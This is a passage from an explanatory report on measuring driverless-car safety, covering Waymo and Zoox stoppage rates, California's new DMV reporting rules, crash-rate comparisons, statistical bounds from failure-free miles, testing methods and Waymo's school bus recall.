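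Zoox's filing for the second quarter of 2026 lists 935 driverless stoppages, assuming one per row, and 50,433 driverless trip records, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*. That is about 1.9 stoppages per 100 trips. This rate can't be compared with Waymo's, because companies can redact parts of their filings and Waymo's public figure measures something else.

That figure is the number of stops at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car. Waymo called its help rate a trade secret when Senator Markey asked for it, but Hubbard found 161,824 such stops in the state data for California in the third quarter of 2026. Over 33.3 million miles, this comes to:

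161,824 ÷ 33,300 thousand miles ≈ 4.9 per 1,000 miles

So a Waymo in California stopped and got help about once every 206 miles, or once every ten hours at an average of 20 miles an hour. The rate was the same in the previous quarter. The total number of requests is probably higher, because this rate excludes those a worker answers while the car is still moving and those the car resolves before anyone answers.

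### New rules from the DMV

In April 2026, California's DMV introduced a second category, the *immobilization*. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a driverless car is immobilized when it has stopped in an active traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely. A car that drives on after a remote worker's advice doesn't count. More than 96 percent of the 1,593 stoppages in the blackout ended with the car driving on, so at most about 64 would have counted as immobilizations. An official who compares two fleets has to check which definition each number uses.

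The California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* (2025) requires companies to report the speed limit, the minutes until a person drove the car, and whether the car stood on rail tracks or obstructed an emergency response. Companies also have to report if several of their cars got stuck within 50 meters of one another, which would help identify a mass stall. Companies with a commercial permit had to submit their first quarterly report by September 30, 2026, according to the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). This memo explains how to submit the reports but does not commit the DMV to publishing them.

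The new rules also abolished *disengagement* reports, in which companies listed the times a test driver took over or the system switched itself off. Journalists often used them to rank companies, although the California DMV (2026) warned that they weren't suitable for that. A cautious company whose drivers took over early looked worse than a careless one.

Companies now report hard braking instead. An event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 meters per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more. These reports would be a useful measure of false alarms if they included Waymo's commercial fleet, which does most of the driving, but the requirement applies only to cars with a test permit.

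The DMV relies on the police to catch driverless cars that drive on when they should have stopped. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a *notice of noncompliance* to the company. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer considered the car dangerous, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). A company that fails to report a notice can lose its permit. But the California State Assembly points out that the notice carries no set penalty and that the police don't have to send the DMV a copy. The DMV may therefore never learn about a notice that a company doesn't report, and violations that no officer sees don't lead to a notice.

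| What to ask for | Who collects it in California | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Stoppages per mile | Utilities commission | Waymo's count for the blackout, and the number of rows in Zoox's filing |
| Length and place of each stoppage, and time until staff arrive | Utilities commission; the DMV collects length and place if a person has to move the car | Withheld for Waymo as of February 2026 |
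| Help per mile | Utilities commission | Waymo's total of stops with remote help |
| Wrongful drive-ons | DMV, through police notices | Cases in recalls, citations and the news |
| Crashes | NHTSA, DMV and utilities commission | Individual reports to NHTSA |

### Good at avoiding injuries, bad at staying out of the way

Crashes are much easier to study. According to a 2024 summary by the California Public Utilities Commission, NHTSA requires companies to report a crash that caused damage or injury if the automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of it. California's own records used to have a large gap because companies with a commercial permit didn't have to send the DMV crash reports until April 2026. For example, a six-car pileup in San Francisco in January 2025 killed a man and his dog and involved an empty Waymo, although the Waymo does not appear to have caused it. The crash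 is missing from Waymo's DMV reports, according to The Frisc. Companies with a commercial permit must now report crashes to the DMV, and will have to continue even if NHTSA drops its requirement.

Raw crash counts mostly reflect fleet growth. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), but its crash rate per mile is falling. Across California, Hubbard counts 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, including the lightest contact, or 6.0 per million miles. That is the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the commission has published comparable data.

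Waymo compares its crash rate with an estimate for human drivers in similar conditions, such as the same city and time of day, according to *Autonomous driving safety* (2026), a forum post about the company's safety page. Waymo claims 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes and 95 percent fewer serious ones, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

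The Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected in a letter to the Senate that 45 percent of the crashes Waymo reports involve a car without passengers, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). An empty seat can't contain an injured person, and it often doesn't trigger an airbag either, which matters if a comparison counts airbags. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it. This is a good objection, but it can't explain the whole difference. Even if every injury had come from the 55 percent of crashes with passengers, and the empty cars would have had injuries at the same rate with people inside, Waymo's rate would rise only from 18 to 33 percent of the human one:

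18% ÷ 0.55 ≈ 33%

Empty seats also don't affect injuries to pedestrians. In late 2025, Waymo claimed 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

The group also found that about 80 percent of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30 percent for human drivers. This could mean that the cars brake in ways that surprise people, but the share can also be high because the cars avoid other kinds of crashes. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, 30 of them rear-end, and a driverless fleet has 20 over the same distance, 16 of them rear-end. Rear-end impacts make up 80 percent of the fleet's crashes, but the fleet has only about half as many of them as the human drivers do.

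Waymo also chooses where and when it drives, which is harder to correct for. It can pause service during a flood warning, when a nurse on the night shift still has to drive to work. The experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times made a similar point about limited operating conditions. Still, the claimed difference is large, and NPR notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The cars very probably cause fewer injuries per mile on the roads where they operate.

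A fleet can achieve this and still be a nuisance, partly for the same reason. A planner that waits whenever it is unsure will hit fewer people and block more streets. Crash statistics record only the benefit of this caution. In California in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars stopped for remote help about 805 times for every collision:

161,824 ÷ 201 ≈ 805

Most of these stops were probably short and harmless. But the injury rate would hardly have changed if there had been twice as many long ones. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) accurately reports both the falling crash rate and the freeway ban.

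The harm from a badly placed stop can also show up in records other than the operator's. If an ambulance arrives late, the patient doesn't appear in any crash report. In February 2025, a cyclist was hurt in San Francisco in a collision that allegedly involved two Waymos, one of which had pulled over in the bike lane. The press learned of it only after the cyclist sued in June, according to The Frisc. Of this year's 186 crashes in Los Angeles County, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped. That count doesn't distinguish a Waymo at a red light from one stranded in a traffic lane, although only the second is likely to be the company's fault.

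News coverage partly fills this gap. In June 2026, CNN published an investigation of complaints about Waymo, many of them from San Francisco. SFist (2026) reports that residents described close calls with cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users, and that city officials said police officers often have to help stalled cars. No agency counts close calls, so complaints may be the only record of them. But the number of complaints also depends on how many people know where to complain and how annoyed they are, so it can't be turned into a rate per mile. An investigation like CNN's is useful for finding kinds of failure that the official categories leave out, but not for comparing fleets.

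### How many clean miles are enough

Companies often point to a long distance without a certain kind of failure. There is a simple way to work out what such a record proves. If a fault strikes at random, r times per mile on average, the chance of driving N miles without seeing it is:

chance of no events = e^(−r × N)

This chance falls to 5 percent when r × N is about 3. So if a fleet has driven N miles without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below:

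upper bound = 3 ÷ N

The table gives the time a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need to show that a fault is rarer than a given rate.

| Fault to rule out | Clean miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 million miles | 3 million | About 5 days |
| Once in 10 million miles | 30 million | 7.5 weeks |
| Once in 100 million miles | 300 million | 75 weeks |

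A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ N, so the fleet would need 4.7 million miles instead of 3 million to show the same thing.

Small fleets can prove very little this way. Tesla reported 3.1 million driverless miles without an injury by October 2026, which only shows that injuries are rarer than about one per million miles. According to the California DMV, a company now has to drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service with ordinary cars. Even after 50,000 perfect miles, a fault could still occur once in about 17,000 miles, which would mean 240 times a week in a fleet the size of Waymo's. Meeting the requirement therefore doesn't show that a system is ready for a large fleet, though the testing can expose a bad one.

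The calculation holds only if conditions stay the same for 75 weeks, which they rarely do. A new city, a snowy winter or a new software version can lead to faults that could not have appeared in the earlier miles. If a version stays in use for ten weeks, the fleet can collect at most 40 million miles with it, enough to rule out a fault that occurs once in 13 million miles. Most of the software usually stays the same between versions, so the older miles are still partly useful, but nobody can calculate exactly how much.

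It also assumes that failures happen independently. An operator could run its fleet for a year without a blackout, conclude that its cars almost never get stuck at dark signals, and then have hundreds of them stuck in one evening.

### Testing before release

Rare faults take so long to appear on public roads that companies try to find them beforehand. The cheapest way is to replay recorded drives, feeding the old sensor data into the new software and checking what it would have done. Replay is excellent for confirming that a new version still handles known problems, because every past failure can become a permanent test.

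However, the recording can't react to the new software. Suppose that the recorded car drove past an open gate at a steady speed and the new version brakes for it at 4 meters per second squared. After one second it should be 2 meters behind the recorded car, and after two seconds 8 meters:

½ × 4 m/s² × (2 s)² = 8 m

From then on, the recorded images no longer match where the car would be. A driver behind who would have had to brake keeps going in the recording. Replay can therefore show that the new version makes a different decision, but often not how that decision would have turned out.

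In a simulator, other road users can respond to the car, and a program can generate thousands of rare scenes by moving objects around. Wan and colleagues found needless stops this way. But a simulator contains only what people put into it. If its wet concrete looks more distinctive than real wet concrete, a car could pass the test and still drive into the concrete on a real street. The simulated drivers and pedestrians may also be more orderly than real ones, and changing the position of a traffic cone won't produce a different kind of situation, such as a traffic break.

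On a closed course, the sensors and the car are real. Engineers can drag a sofa into the lane, hang a chain across it or lay out a fire hose. This reveals problems that a simulator smooths over, such as how few echoes come back from a thin chain. But each run takes time, and the 3/N rule applies here too. If a car stops for the chain in all 30 runs, it might still miss it one time in ten:

3 ÷ 30 = 10%

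A car can also pass a test for the wrong reason. If a trash can stands beside a utility pole, the car may avoid the pole only because it is steering around the trash can. This may have happened on real streets before Waymo's utility pole recall.

None of these methods can include an object that nobody thought of. They work best when the fleet also reports unexpected events, so that engineers can turn one event into many tests. Outsiders see little of this work. California's old disengagement reports left out simulation and private roads. The new rules at least require a *safety case* that the DMV can question, which is a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

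### Checking a fix: school buses

After a company finds a fault, it still has to show that the repair worked. Waymo's long-running trouble with school buses shows how difficult this is.

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by November. In one of them, according to NPR, the car passed the bus while a student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools reported six cases since May, the latest on November 11, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). These counts include only the cases that somebody noticed, and NHTSA reasoned that a fleet driving 2 million miles a week had very likely passed other stopped school buses before.

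The cause was a rule that Waymo's cars should keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. When a car had stopped for a school bus, its software could determine that it was holding the bus up and drive on "in order to cease impeding the other vehicle", according to the recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025). The rule makes sense behind a city bus that is trying to pull out, so tests with city buses would not have exposed the problem.

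The recall covers software from August 20, 2025 until the November 5 release, and Waymo had updated every car by November 17. If the first Atlanta case happened in May, this software could not have caused it. There was probably more than one fault, or the fault was older than the recall suggests.

The violations continued after the fix, though the early counts are confusing. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district listed at least five after the fix. But the district wrote to Waymo on November 20, only three days after the last cars got the update, so if the five come from that letter, some probably happened while the update was still spreading through the fleet. Austin's 20th citation of the school year, issued by December 1, is stronger evidence, because the district told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over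 robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025) that it came after the November 17 fix. To settle such disputes, a regulator needs to know which software version each car was running.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to check whether Waymo's recall had worked. The agency noted that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars significantly and had received no citations since March 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

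Both statements can be true. Most of the later violations may have happened between November 2025 and March 2026, which would mean that the first fix was inadequate and a later change helped. Even if most violations came after the first fix, that doesn't show that the cars got worse, because the fleet was growing and school districts had started looking for violations.

Waymo's clean record since March is worth more than it may seem. Austin issued 20 citations in about 15 weeks of school in the fall of 2025, or 1.3 a week. Between the end of March and early November 2026 there were roughly 20 weeks of school, and at the old rate they would have brought about 27 citations in Austin alone. With none, the upper bound is:

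3 ÷ 20 weeks = 0.15 a week

That would be a reduction of at least nearly 90 percent, if the buses' cameras were still recording, the district was still issuing citations, and the Waymos were still driving there when the buses ran. The summer miles don't count because there were hardly any school buses to pass.

A citation count also combines violations that have different causes. In Austin on January 12, 2026, the Waymo stopped correctly, then drove on because a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. This violation came after the fix, but an update that only stopped the car from yielding too readily could not have prevented it. Investigators might miss this cause if they looked only at software, or blame the wrong part of the system if they only counted violations.

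The most informative measure would be the number of stopped school buses that the cars met and the share that they passed illegally. If the fleet met 2,000 a week, three weeks without an illegal pass would show that it illegally passes fewer than one in 2,000, and 15 such weeks would show fewer than one in 10,000. Comparing the cars' share with that of human drivers, as recorded by cameras on the buses, would test Waymo's claim that its updated cars do better than people. Waymo should be able to find most of these encounters in its logs, and NHTSA can demand the figures.
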